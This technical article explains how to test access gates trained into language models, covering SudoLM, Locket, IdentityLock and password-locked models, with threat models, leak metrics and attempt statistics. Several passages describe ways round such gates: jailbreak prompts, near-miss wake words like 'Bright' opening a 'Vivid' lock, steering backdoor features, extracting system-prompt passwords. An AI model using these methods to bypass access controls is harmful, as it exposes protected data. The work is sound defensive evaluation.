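# Testing whether a language model's knowledge gate holds: wrong keys, rephrasing, jailbreaks and extraction

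## What a knowledge gate is and how it is trained into a model

A knowledge gate is a mechanism that makes a language model give certain knowledge only to authorised users. For example, a hospital might want a chatbot that discusses drug doses with its doctors but politely declines the same question from a visitor to its website. The chatbot could identify doctors by a secret string, a role or an account. The most direct way to build a gate is to train it into the model, so that the same model serves both groups.

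### Where the knowledge is

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time until the predictions fit the training text. To predict the word after "The capital of France is", the network needs some form of that fact in its weights. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), this section's main example, uses the term parametric knowledge for what a model has memorised in training without anyone writing it down as a record. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates of 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter, or 1.75 to 3.5 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

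Unlike a database, which returns the same entry however one asks for it, a language model can give a fact in one question format and fail to give it in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 simple facts through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model and tested each in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false checks. If every format drew on one store, a fact that the model could give in one format should have been available in all the others it could handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this, it was not. The study also found small groups of components whose removal damaged a fact in one format but left it almost intact in the others. So a gate trained on plain questions may barely touch the parts of the network that handle a true-or-false version.

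Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can add facts or change how the model responds to a kind of request. A refusal, meaning a reply that declines to answer, usually comes from the second kind of change. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour, and an operator can attach or remove it. The common type, LoRA, keeps the original weights as they are and stores the change to each large table of weights as the product of two much narrower tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, two tables of 4,096 by 16 take up less than 1% of the space.

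### Why anyone would gate it

The same answer can be safe to give one person and dangerous to give another. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, and so does someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. A system that judges only the wording of the question can't tell them apart, so it will refuse some researchers and help some attackers. In a milder case, a model that refuses all questions about prescription drugs also refuses licensed clinicians.

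Companies had access rules for staff records before language models existed. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Permissioned LLMs* that these rules can break down completely once a company fine-tunes one model on all its data and lets employees with different access rights query it. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) propose a commercial use for gates in *Locket*, where chatbot providers would sell maths or coding help as separate features that customers pay to unlock.

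One model per group of users would do the job, at a price. With N features to lock, He and colleagues count 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 separate models, which is 15 for just four features. A filter that inspects finished answers is cheaper, but Liu and colleagues object that the model behind it mixes gated and public matter in one reply, so the filter blocks answers that public knowledge alone could have supplied. Hence the attempts to put the gate inside a single model, or right next to it. There are four places where it can sit:

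- A key in the prompt. The model gives its full performance only when a secret string stands in the input, as in the password-locked models that Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.
- An adapter that the server chooses. In Locket, the server looks up the customer's account and attaches an adapter that refuses each feature the customer has not paid for.
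- A secret arrangement of the weights. With the Tiered Language Models of El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, anyone may download the weights, and the key is a list of components, about 5% of the total, to swap around before running them.
- A removable module. Training confines a subject such as virology to a set of extra neurons, which the operator can delete or leave in place; Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a design of this kind, GRAM.

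Designers can also combine them. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a key in the prompt decides which adapter the system uses. (That system is called LOCKET too, and is a different one from He and colleagues' Locket.)

### Training the gate, step by step

Key-conditioned fine-tuning is further training that teaches a model to answer when the key is in the prompt and to refuse when it is not. SudoLM, named after the Unix command that lets a user act with administrator's rights, is a clear example.

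To make the key, Liu and colleagues draw 10 random numbers within the size of the model's vocabulary and turn each into its token. The result is a meaningless string of word fragments from several languages that no ordinary user would type by accident. An authorised user puts the string in the system prompt, the part of the input that normally carries the operator's instructions, ahead of the question. When Liu and colleagues put it in the user's message instead, the model treated it as a puzzle and tried to work out which languages the fragments came from. All authorised users share one key, which stays the same for the life of the model.

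Next come the training examples. Each consists of an input, a reply that the model should prefer and a reply that it should reject:

| Input | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gated question with the key | Full answer | Refusal |
| Gated question without the key | Refusal | Full answer |
| Public question | Full answer | Refusal |

The first two rows differ only in the key, which reverses which of the two replies is preferred. The refusals come from lists of ten stock replies. The refusals for medical questions send the user to a doctor. Several of the refusals for private facts apologise for not being authorised to disclose the information, which also tells a stranger that there is something to disclose.

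The third step is the training itself, with a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. SudoLM takes its loss from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) as a simpler way to train models on human preferences. With Q(*y*) as shorthand for a ratio between two models, the loss for a gated question with the key reads:

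$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log Q(y_w) - \beta \log Q(y_l)\big), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{f_\theta(y \mid \lambda, x)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y \mid \lambda, x)}$$

Here *x* is the question and λ the key. The preferred reply is *y<sub>w</sub>* and the rejected one *y<sub>l</sub>* (for "win" and "lose"). The model in training is *f<sub>θ</sub>*, where θ stands for its weights, and *f<sub>θ</sub>*(*y<sub>w</sub>* | λ, *x*) is the probability it assigns to the whole preferred reply when the input contains the key and the question. The reference model *f*<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before this training, so Q(*y*) measures how much more likely the reply *y* has become since training began. The developer sets the number β in advance, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) maps any number to a value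 between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when σ is near 1.

The two models start out identical, so Q is 1 for both replies, both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Now suppose β is 0.5 and training makes the full answer 20 times as likely and the refusal one-twentieth as likely. The bracket is then about 3, σ is about 0.95 and the loss is about 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues show that each training step raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, and that the pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most influence.

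For public questions the formula is the same without λ, and the total loss is the sum of the two. Read literally, these formulas never train the model to refuse, because the first always includes the key and the second covers only public questions. The refusals have to come from the middle row of the table, which Liu and colleagues describe in words as the same formula with λ removed and the refusal in place of *y<sub>w</sub>*.

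Other methods keep the pairing but change the loss or the locked behaviour. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) uses ordinary next-token training, where the target is the right answer when the key is present and a one-line block marker when it is missing. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to imitate a much weaker model when the password was absent, which is harder for an outsider to notice than a refusal.

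### What SudoLM achieved

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three of Meta's Llama models, with two kinds of gated knowledge. One was a whole subject, medicine. For this they took about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors from an online medical forum, held out a fifth for testing, and had GPT-4 write 1,000 non-medical questions to represent public knowledge.

The other was *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for testing whether a model can forget. It has 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote them from preset details such as birthplace, genre and the parents' occupations. An earlier attempt without preset details had produced authors who were mostly born in the 1970s and wrote books with "shadows" or "whispers" in the title. Because the authors are invented, no model can have read about them before, so whatever it knows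 about them came from the fine-tuning. SudoLM's developers first fine-tuned each model on all the authors and then gated 20 of them, which makes 400 gated questions and 3,600 public ones.

The authors scored answers by ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's reply. The first three columns of figures below are theirs, and the last follows from their precision and recall scores.

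| Model | Before learning the authors | Learned, no gate | Gated, with the key | Gated, no key: detailed replies to 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.281 | 0.947 | 0.933 | about 69 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.317 | 0.963 | 0.958 | about 5 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.322 | 0.983 | 0.976 | about 43 |

With the key, then, the gate costs almost nothing. The scores are within 0.014 of a model with no gate at all.

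For gated questions asked without the key, Liu and colleagues' main table lists only "Refusal", which is too generous. Their second set of scores counts a detailed reply as correct for public questions and for gated questions asked with the key, and as an error for gated questions asked without it. A model that answers everything scores 90.91%, which fits a test with 4,000 questions that deserve an answer and 400 that deserve a refusal. Llama 3 answered 95.30% of the 4,000, or 3,812. Those made up 98.88% of its detailed replies, so it gave about 3,855 in total, including about 43 to gated questions asked without the key. The same calculation for Llama 2 7B gives 69, or 17% of the gated questions. Some of these replies may have been wrong, since the scores record only whether a reply was detailed. Oddly, the same models refused every time in a separate small test with random wrong keys.

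The medical gate did better. By the same measure, fewer than 1% of its gated questions drew a detailed reply without the key. This is probably because medical questions look different from other questions, whereas the 20 gated authors look exactly like the other 180, so the model has to memorize which names are off limits. Gating some employees' records while leaving the rest open is closer to the author case.

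Most of the medical knowledge that the gate protected had been in the model since its first training on general text, and nobody had a list of it. GPT-4 compared the replies with the doctors' own and scored Llama 3 at 81.2 before any medical fine-tuning, 91.8 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 92.5 with the gate and the key.

General ability fell slightly, mostly from memorising the authors. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Llama 3's score dropped from 65.2 to 62.7 when it learned the authors, and to 61.5 with the gate. The gate caused no further drop in the two Llama 2 models. Adding or removing the key changed no multiple-choice score by more than 0.4 points.

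### The answers are still there

The key is ten random tokens and contains no facts about the invented novelists, so if a model reproduces nearly the whole reference answer with the key in its prompt and declines without it, the answer was in the weights both times. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and exhibits it if it performs well across ordinary inputs. Key-conditioned fine-tuning changes what the model exhibits. The loss compares the probabilities of two replies to an input, and nothing in it rewards removing a fact. The examples with the key reward keeping the facts, because the model must still give the full answer when the key is present.

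Studies of models' internals fit this. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used DPO to make the small model GPT-2 less toxic and found that the weights barely changed and the components that promote toxic text were all still there. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later found that explanation incomplete in four models, though the disagreement is about how the suppression works. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple statistical predictors, on a model's internal states to predict what it would say once a jailbreak got past its refusals. For the largest of their three models, the correlation was typically around 0.7. Some probes trained on the version from before refusal training also worked on the later version, but others failed, so refused facts may not all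 stay in the same place.

Getting past a gate does not always produce accurate answers. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) removed the internal signal that triggers political censorship from four models. Three then answered accurately, but the fourth made up events in 72% of its replies, apparently because its factual knowledge and its censorship shared the same machinery.

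Security researchers call this structure a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then does something else. Usually an attacker plants the trigger, but in SudoLM the owner does, and Liu and colleagues say they designed the key as a backdoor trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of backdoor, including password-locking, in an 8-billion-parameter model and found five internal features that recurred across them. When the researchers artificially strengthened these features one at a time on prompts with no password, four of the five broke the lock in 83% to 100% of cases. They had used the password to find the features, so an outsider without it could not use the same method, but the result does mean that the password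 works by pushing the model into a state that something else could also produce. The trigger may also leave marks in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports reading one of the trigger's tokens from the weights in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

Someone without the key can therefore get the gated knowledge either by finding the key or by finding another input, or a change to the weights, that makes the model answer anyway. A long, random key does not protect against the second approach.

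## Setting up the test: the attacker, the test facts and the measure of a leak

Whether a gate holds depends on who attacks it, which facts they want and what counts as a leak. A tester has to settle all three before running any attack, because a different choice can change the same model's result from a pass to a fail.

In an invented example, a company fine-tunes a chatbot on 400 staff facts: the salary, home town, line manager and starting date of each of 100 employees. The personnel office has a key to these facts. Everyone else at the company can use the chatbot, but it should refuse to reveal them.

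### What the attacker has

Security researchers usually distinguish black-box access, where the attacker can only send prompts and read replies, from white-box access, where the attacker also has the model's weights. Testing a gate requires finer levels. He et al. define some for Locket, their system of adapters that lock unpaid features. Their mildest attacker uses simple jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give what it was trained to refuse. These need no computation, only some invention, such as wrapping the question in a story about the end of the world. A better-equipped attacker has a different model with the same kind of gate, looks for prompts that break it, and tries them on the target. This can work because a prompt that works on one model often works on others. The strongest attacker has an exact copy of the target and refines prompts against it. Another attacker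 uses somebody else's credentials instead.

| What the attacker has | How the attack runs | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Asks the deployed model, rewording by hand | Curious users do not get through |
| Someone else's key or login | Asks as if entitled | Keys are hard to guess, and lending one does not help for long |
| A different model with the same kind of gate | Searches for prompts there and sends the best to the target | Outsiders who know the method but lack the model do not get through |
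| A copy of the target | Searches for prompts against the copy, then sends them to the target | The searches that the tester ran fail even in the best conditions for the attacker |
| The weights, to change at will | Fine-tunes the model, or edits or removes parts of it | The gate survives release of the weights, against the changes tried |

In He and colleagues' test, the attacker has a copy of the target but uses it only to prepare a prompt, which must then work on the provider's server with the adapter attached. Anyone who could use the copy freely would remove the adapter, so this attacker is mainly a way to measure the worst that prompts can do. He and colleagues call it an upper bound, which is fair for the search methods they ran. They also expect that stronger attacks may get past Locket one day.

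The Locket paper excludes attackers who can change the model's weights, because Locket's customers have no access to the weights and earlier work had already reactivated locked features by fine-tuning. El Feghali and colleagues assume attackers can change the weights, since anyone can download their Tiered Language Models. A low attack success rate against Locket is therefore not evidence that a gate in a downloadable model would hold.

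Borrowed keys aside, a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can. For example, someone with a copy of the model can also do everything that a person with only a chat window can do. A leak to a weaker attacker therefore counts against the gate at every level above. A clean result against a strong attacker covers the weaker ones only if the tester has also tried simple tricks, because an automated search can fail where a simple trick would have worked.

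At the invented company, the relevant attackers are employees using the chat window, some of whom have a friend in the personnel office. The company should also search for prompts that get past the gate on a copy of the model, which is easy because it owns the model. Attacks on the weights matter only if the company puts the chatbot on staff laptops.

### Invented facts or real subjects

If the company tested its gate with questions about a famous chief executive, a correct answer would prove little, because the model could have learned it from a newspaper in its initial training. TOFU avoids this problem by asking about invented authors, whom a model can only have learned about in fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues compare these authors to a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Famous subjects are much harder to control. Maini and colleagues cite an attempt to make a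 model forget Harry Potter, which looked promising until later work showed that some of the information remained.

A model can guess even an invented fact. Many of the invented authors in TOFU's first draft were born in 1975, so a model that had never heard of them could have scored points by guessing that year. Staff facts have the same weakness, since a company with one big office will have many employees from the same town. A tester therefore needs to know how many answers a model gets right without having seen the facts, and the best way to find out is to ask a model that went through the same training without them. Maini and colleagues call this a retain model and treat it as the gold standard for forgetting. If training a second model is too expensive, the tester can invent another 100 employees, leave them out of the training, and ask the gated model about them under the same attack.

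Real subjects are closer to what owners want to gate, but they make leaks hard to define. In the medical test by Liu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B scored 75.4 before any medical fine-tuning and 84.1 with the gate and the key. The gate is also meant to withhold the knowledge behind the 75.4, but there is no version of the model without that knowledge to use as a baseline. In mathematics, a person or a model can also work out an answer that nobody has leaked.

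Real subjects also overlap. When He and colleagues locked general knowledge in Llama 3, its maths score fell from 0.28 to 0.22, although maths was supposed to stay open. They attribute the drop to the maths questions in their general-knowledge set.

The drawback of invented facts is that they are few, tidy and unconnected to anything else. El Feghali and colleagues tested with made-up biographies, a new language and instruction-following, and describe all three as stand-ins for dangerous capabilities that their small models could not have. A gate that protects a list of 400 facts may do worse with virology, which is spread through the general training text. It makes sense to use both kinds of test, with invented facts to measure how much leaks and a real subject to check whether the gate separates that subject from related ones.

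### Scoring the replies

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that count as successful. The cheapest rule counts every reply without refusal words as a success. He and colleagues use this rule, looking for words such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "unable". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, is at least 10 characters long and does not begin with a provider's block message. A program can apply this fuller rule to 215,000 replies at no cost.

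Keyword matching counts "I'm sorry you had trouble finding this. She earns 61,400 euros" as a refusal and "Her pay is her own business" as a leak. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) dropped the method after frequent misjudgments in trial runs. It also counts a wrong salary as a leak, which is the most important error when testing a gate. DeepSeek-7B-Math, one of the models in the Locket tests, solves only 40% of the maths problems with no lock, so an attack that removed every refusal would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% but get the attacker only about 40% of the correct answers.

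Comparing replies with the true answers fixes this, provided that the comparison checks the right words. Suppose the true answer is "Maria Okafor earns 61,400 euros a year" and the model replies "Maria Okafor earns 48,000 euros a year". Six of the seven words match, so the ROUGE-L recall is 0.86, although the reply does not reveal her salary. This helps explain why models that had never seen the authors in TOFU scored around 0.3 on questions about them. Exact matching, on the other hand, misses "a bit over sixty-one thousand", which should count as a leak. For short facts, the best method is probably to look for the fact itself in any reasonable form and have a person read the doubtful cases.

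Maini and colleagues also have a score, the truth ratio, that works when the model gives no answer. For each question, GPT-4 writes a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same form. The ratio is the average probability the model assigns to the wrong answers divided by the probability it assigns to the paraphrase, with both adjusted for length. If the wrong answers average 0.02 and the paraphrase gets 0.2, the ratio is 0.1, and the model clearly favours the right answer even if it refuses when asked. The tester needs the model's probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not show.

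Longer answers, such as medical advice, usually need a judge, which is either a classifier trained for the job or a general chat model told to grade. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a June 2026 check of such judges, compared both kinds with human verdicts on 596 replies. The classifier had a precision of 0.835, which means that people agreed with 83.5% of the jailbreaks it reported, and a recall of 0.974, which means that it caught 97.4% of the real ones. Three chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ran from 0.65 down to 0.06. The effect on the reported figure follows from the definitions:

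$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{true ASR} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

If 100 replies are real jailbreaks, the classifier will report about 117, and the worst chat model used as a judge will report about 7. The study recommends checking the judge on a sample labelled by people and correcting the attack success rate (ASR) for precision. Because recall can be this low, the correction should account for recall too.

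Chat-model judges are also easy to fool. Adding harmless-sounding text around an unchanged harmful reply flipped their verdicts 57% to 100% of the time, and adding just one refusal sentence in front flipped them 39% to 88% of the time. A gated model trained on stock refusals could easily produce a refusal followed by harmful content without anyone intending it.

The judge's precision also falls as leaks get rarer. If 4 of 400 replies contain a leak and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it will report about 20 false leaks, five times the number of real ones. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports false-positive rates for this reason. It also grades with a model that has no refusal training, because a model with that training may refuse to read the harmful text. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the judge agreed with human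 raters on 92 of 97 replies, and all five errors counted a harmless reply as a success for the attacker. This bias makes the reported leak larger than the true one, which is tolerable when defending a gate but overstates an attack's success.

Results for one judge do not carry over to another. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, the best of four judges agreed with people on 82% of replies, and another on 69%. Most jailbreak judges are also not quite suited to a gate test, because they check for harmful text and a salary isn't harmful. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) comes closer by testing whether the reply answers what the user asked. But a made-up salary also answers the question, so a judge in a gate test must be given the true answer.

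To learn how much an attacker has gained, the tester should count leaked facts rather than replies that leak. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, control what a model may repeat from documents in its prompt. They report a leakage rate, the share of replies that disclose anything beyond the user's permission. A reply that lists the salaries of a whole department adds as much to this rate as a reply that reveals one salary.

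### The recovered share

In the invented company's test, the model gives 380 of the 400 facts correctly with the key, which is 95%. A model never trained on them gets 20 right, or 5%, by guessing. Under attack, without the key, the gated model gets 56 right, or 14%. The recovered share puts the attack on a scale from the model that never learned the facts (0) to the same gated model with the key (1):

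$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{attack} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}} = \frac{14 - 5}{95 - 5} = 10\%$$

The attacker has 56 correct answers, a raw score of 14%, but about 20 of those would have come from guessing, which leaves about 36. The gate was protecting 360 answers, because the key holder would also have to guess to get the other 20. The leak is therefore about 10%, and reporting 14% would overstate it. An attacker who doesn't know which 36 answers reflect real knowledge is in an even weaker position.

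The tester has to measure the floor by running the same attack on the untrained model. A prompt that stops a model from refusing may also make it guess more, and if the floor came from plain questions, the extra lucky guesses would look like leaks. A gate that refuses everything scores −6%, because it gets nothing right while the untrained model gets some answers right by guessing.

The recovered share can give a different impression from the raw score. With SudoLM's Llama 3, the floor on TOFU is 0.322 and the ceiling is 0.976. An attack that scored 0.45 would have a recovered share of only 20%, although it would seem to have got nearly half of each answer. In the medical test, the floor is 81.2 and the ceiling is 92.5. An attack that made the gate answer as well as the model did before its medical fine-tuning would have a recovered share of zero, even though a user without the key would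 get full medical advice. The recovered share therefore measures only knowledge that the floor model lacks. If a gate must also cover what the model already knew, the comparison needs a different floor, such as the score of a model that refuses.

An average may also not show how the leak is spread across people. The 36 facts could be one fact about each of 36 people or the complete records of nine, and each of the nine would probably be harmed more.

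### The access-advantage measures

Jayaraman and colleagues proposed a general measure, access advantage, for systems they call Permissioned LLMs. In these systems, each security domain (a body of data with its own access rules) has its own adapter, and the server attaches only the adapters that match the user's credentials. To measure access advantage, an auditor asks the same question about a domain twice, first logged in as a user entitled to that domain and then as a user entitled only to other domains. The access control passes if the first reply draws on the domain's data more than the second does by at least a threshold α.

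The Utility Gap Index (UGI) applies this to task scores. If *U* is a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers, then for questions from domain *i*:

$$\text{gap}(i,j) = \big|\,U(\text{adapter } i) - U(\text{adapter } j)\,\big|$$

The UGI is the average gap over all pairs of domains. The Domain Distinguishability Index (DDI) uses membership inference, a family of methods that use a model's behaviour to infer whether a text was in its training data. The auditor attaches domain *i*'s adapter and tries to tell domain *i*'s training texts from those of another domain. A common score is the AUC, the chance that a random text from domain *i* gets a higher membership score than a random text from the other domain. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A high AUC is bad in privacy research but good here, because it means that the model has learned from domain *i* and not from the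 other.

Jayaraman and colleagues tested this on two models and five datasets. The DDI was mostly close to 1. The UGI reached about 0.5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in ten topics, and was near zero on PubMedQA, whose biomedical questions they had split into domains by automatic clustering. They conclude that the DDI is the better measure because it detected the separate adapters even on PubMedQA. It did so less clearly for Llama 3.1, where four of the five membership methods gave an AUC between 0.77 and 0.90. But the near-zero UGI matters more for judging leaks. Users with the wrong adapter answered the PubMedQA questions about as well as users with the right one, because the domains were so alike.

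The UGI can also mislead because it rises with the model's accuracy for authorised users. *PermDoRA* (2026), a later study, reports a UGI of 0.158 for questions about art, where the model got 16.3% right with its module and 0.5% in the baseline. This is below the 0.2 that Jayaraman and colleagues consider sufficient for accuracy scores, even though the baseline got almost nothing right. The threshold can also be too lenient. If the invented company's model revealed 296 of the 400 facts without the key, the gap would be 95% minus 74%, or 0.21, and the gate would pass even though the recovered share was 77%.

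The auditor in this scheme asks ordinary questions, and the measures assume that nobody can tamper with credentials. This is reasonable for a system that never loads the other adapters, because no prompt can extract facts that are not in the running model, and the audit only has to check that the server attaches the right adapter. When access depends on a key in the prompt, the running model contains the facts for every user, so the gate could pass the audit and still fail at the first jailbreak attempt.

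### How many attempts are enough

If a tester makes *n* attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate *p* may still be above zero, since the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, the chance is close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>, and *e*<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 100 failed attempts the bound is about 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to get it below 0.1%. The approximation is slightly too high for very small tests. After ten failed attempts it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

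An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. A tester who made only 30 attempts would see no success 55% of the time, and might well report that the gate held. If the true success rate equals the upper 95% bound from a run with no successes, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester did has a 95% chance of getting in. A clean run can therefore never rule out a successful attack by someone as persistent as the tester.

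Real attempts are not independent, so repeated attempts may succeed more or less often than independence would predict. In tests by He and colleagues, the models ran at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token, so sending the same prompt 100 times gives the same reply 100 times. Leaks also cluster. If 8 of the invented company's 400 facts leak every time and the other 392 never do, the average rate is 2%, but someone who wants one of the 392 will fail however many times they try. On the other hand, attackers learn from failures, which makes later attempts better, and a wording that works for one employee will probably work for the next.

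This changes what *n* should count, because one jailbreak wording put to all 400 questions is closer to one trial of that wording than to 400 trials of the gate. A bound of 3/400 would therefore be far too low. The tester needs many different wordings, but the best of many attacks can look successful by luck. If twenty useless attacks on the invented model each got about 20 facts right by chance, the best would get around 28, which looks like a small leak. Choosing the best attack using one half of the facts and measuring it on the other half avoids this error.

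## Testing wrong keys, stolen keys and claimed roles

The easiest attack on a gate with a key is to try a wrong key. Liu and colleagues tested this on SudoLM with random keys drawn in the same way as the real one, ten each of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. They asked all three Llama models gated questions with each key, and the models refused every time, both for medicine and for the invented authors. Liu and colleagues conclude that only the exact key opens the gate and that getting in without it is nearly impossible.

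By the 3/*n* rule, thirty failures can't rule out that up to about 10% of random strings would open the gate. The bigger problem is how little the thirty keys had in common with the real one. They contained 350 tokens in total, and Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000, so each token had a 10 in 32,000 chance of being one of the ten in the real key. That leaves only about a one in ten chance that any of the thirty keys contained even one right token. The test shows that unrelated gibberish fails, but it doesn't cover keys with nine right tokens out of ten, or with the right tokens in the wrong order.

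Liu and colleagues also report no test of whether a jailbreak or a rephrased question gets around the key, so their robustness results cover only attempts to find the key.

### Why guessing is the wrong worry

If only the exact key works, the number of possible 10-token keys is

$$32{,}000^{10} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{45}$$

An attacker who tried a million keys a second would need about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> years to get through half the possible keys. Even a 3-token key has 33 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at one a second would take a million years, so there is no point in making the key longer.

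None of this matters once somebody passes the key on, because SudoLM's single shared key works for anyone who has it. Few people will memorise a string of gibberish, so most will keep it in notes, scripts and chat messages. Suppose 12 people in the invented company's personnel office hold the key, and each independently has a 2% chance per year of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 22% in the first year and 52% over three years. The company can't tell from the server's logs whose copy leaked, because all the copies are identical.

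Liu and colleagues do warn about leaked keys, and they list the fixed key as a limitation. The link between the key and the answers is in the weights, so replacing the key would mean training the model again, both to accept the new key and to refuse the old one. The system in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* is easier to repair. There the operator can swap the key and retrain only the small network that reads it and picks the adapter, though anyone with the stolen key has full access until then.

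The useful measurements for a stolen key are how long it takes to replace and whether it still unlocks anything afterwards. There is no need to test whether it works before then. The second measurement is easy to forget with a trained gate, because the old key stops working only if the new training has taught the model to refuse it.

A key can also leak through the model itself. Some operators skip the training and write a password into the system prompt, with an instruction to check it. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, tested this setup in 500 invented scenarios, each with one request that included the password and one that didn't. When the user had not given the password, the small open model Qwen-3 4B printed it in 36% of its replies, and the 14-billion-parameter version did so in 4.6%. Seven commercial models from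 OpenAI and Google never printed it, but several sometimes responded incorrectly to users who supplied the right password. GPT-4o gave a correct reply to only 83.4% of these users.

Printing the password is worse than leaking one fact, because the attacker can use it to ask for everything else. A model may also leak a secret without printing it. According to *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its prompt, its harmless replies carry some information about it. An attacker model trained to exploit this recovered full Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

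SudoLM avoids this leak, since an outsider's conversation never contains the key. Its loss also scores only the replies, so training never rewards the model for writing the key.

### Keys that are almost right

In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) address a different kind of leak, the theft of API keys. A company that pays a provider to fine-tune a hosted model receives an API key, a code that its software sends with every request. Anyone who copies the key can use the model. Their method, IdentityLock, adds a second barrier by making the model answer only if the prompt begins with certain wake words, such as "Hey! SylphicMind!", where SylphicMind is the model's name.

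To train the lock, Su and colleagues put the wake words in front of 90% of the training questions and kept the right answers. They left the other 10% without wake words and changed every answer to "Sorry, I don't know." They tested the lock on six open models and GPT-4o mini. With the wake words, the models answered nearly every question. Without them, the open models answered fewer than 1% of the questions in most tests, though one answered 14% on a Chinese multiple-choice benchmark, and GPT-4o mini answered 19% of a set of medical questions.

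Su and colleagues then tried wrong wake words on two locked models. The correct wake word was the dictionary word "Vivid" for one model and the invented word "SylphicMind" for the other. The table gives the share of questions each model answered.

| Wrong wake word | Lock set to "Vivid" | Lock set to "SylphicMind" |
|---|---|---|
| Three words of similar meaning | 99.81%, 99.81%, 100% | 99.81%, 0.19%, 0.19% |
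| "Echo" | 17.29% | 0% |
| "Spark" | 33.09% | 0% |
| Twelve random characters | 3.53% | 0% |

"Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" opened the "Vivid" lock almost completely. This is probably because none of the refusal examples in training had a wake word, not even a wrong one, so the model could fit the data by learning to answer whenever the prompt began with a word roughly like "Vivid". The invented wake word worked much better, but "EtherealMind", which has the same ending as the real one, opened that lock too.

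Su and colleagues recommend invented wake words, which don't reduce accuracy. They also argue that anyone working through the dictionary would trigger so many refusals that the owner would notice. That may be true for "SylphicMind", but with "Vivid" a single unrelated word got a third of the questions answered. Their method also builds the wake words from the model's name, which disgruntled employees, one of the groups they want to keep out, probably know.

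SudoLM's training has the same gap, since its refusal examples contain no wrong keys. Random strings failed to unlock the model in its test, but they were also the weakest attack on IdentityLock. A tester should start with small changes to the real key. Replacing each token of a 10-token key in turn with 20 random alternatives gives 200 near misses, and testing each on 20 gated questions takes 4,000 prompts. The tester should then try keys with a token missing, keys with two tokens swapped, and the real key in the wrong place, such as after the question. For El Feghali and colleagues' Tiered Language Models, where the key is a list of components to swap, a near miss is a partly correct list.

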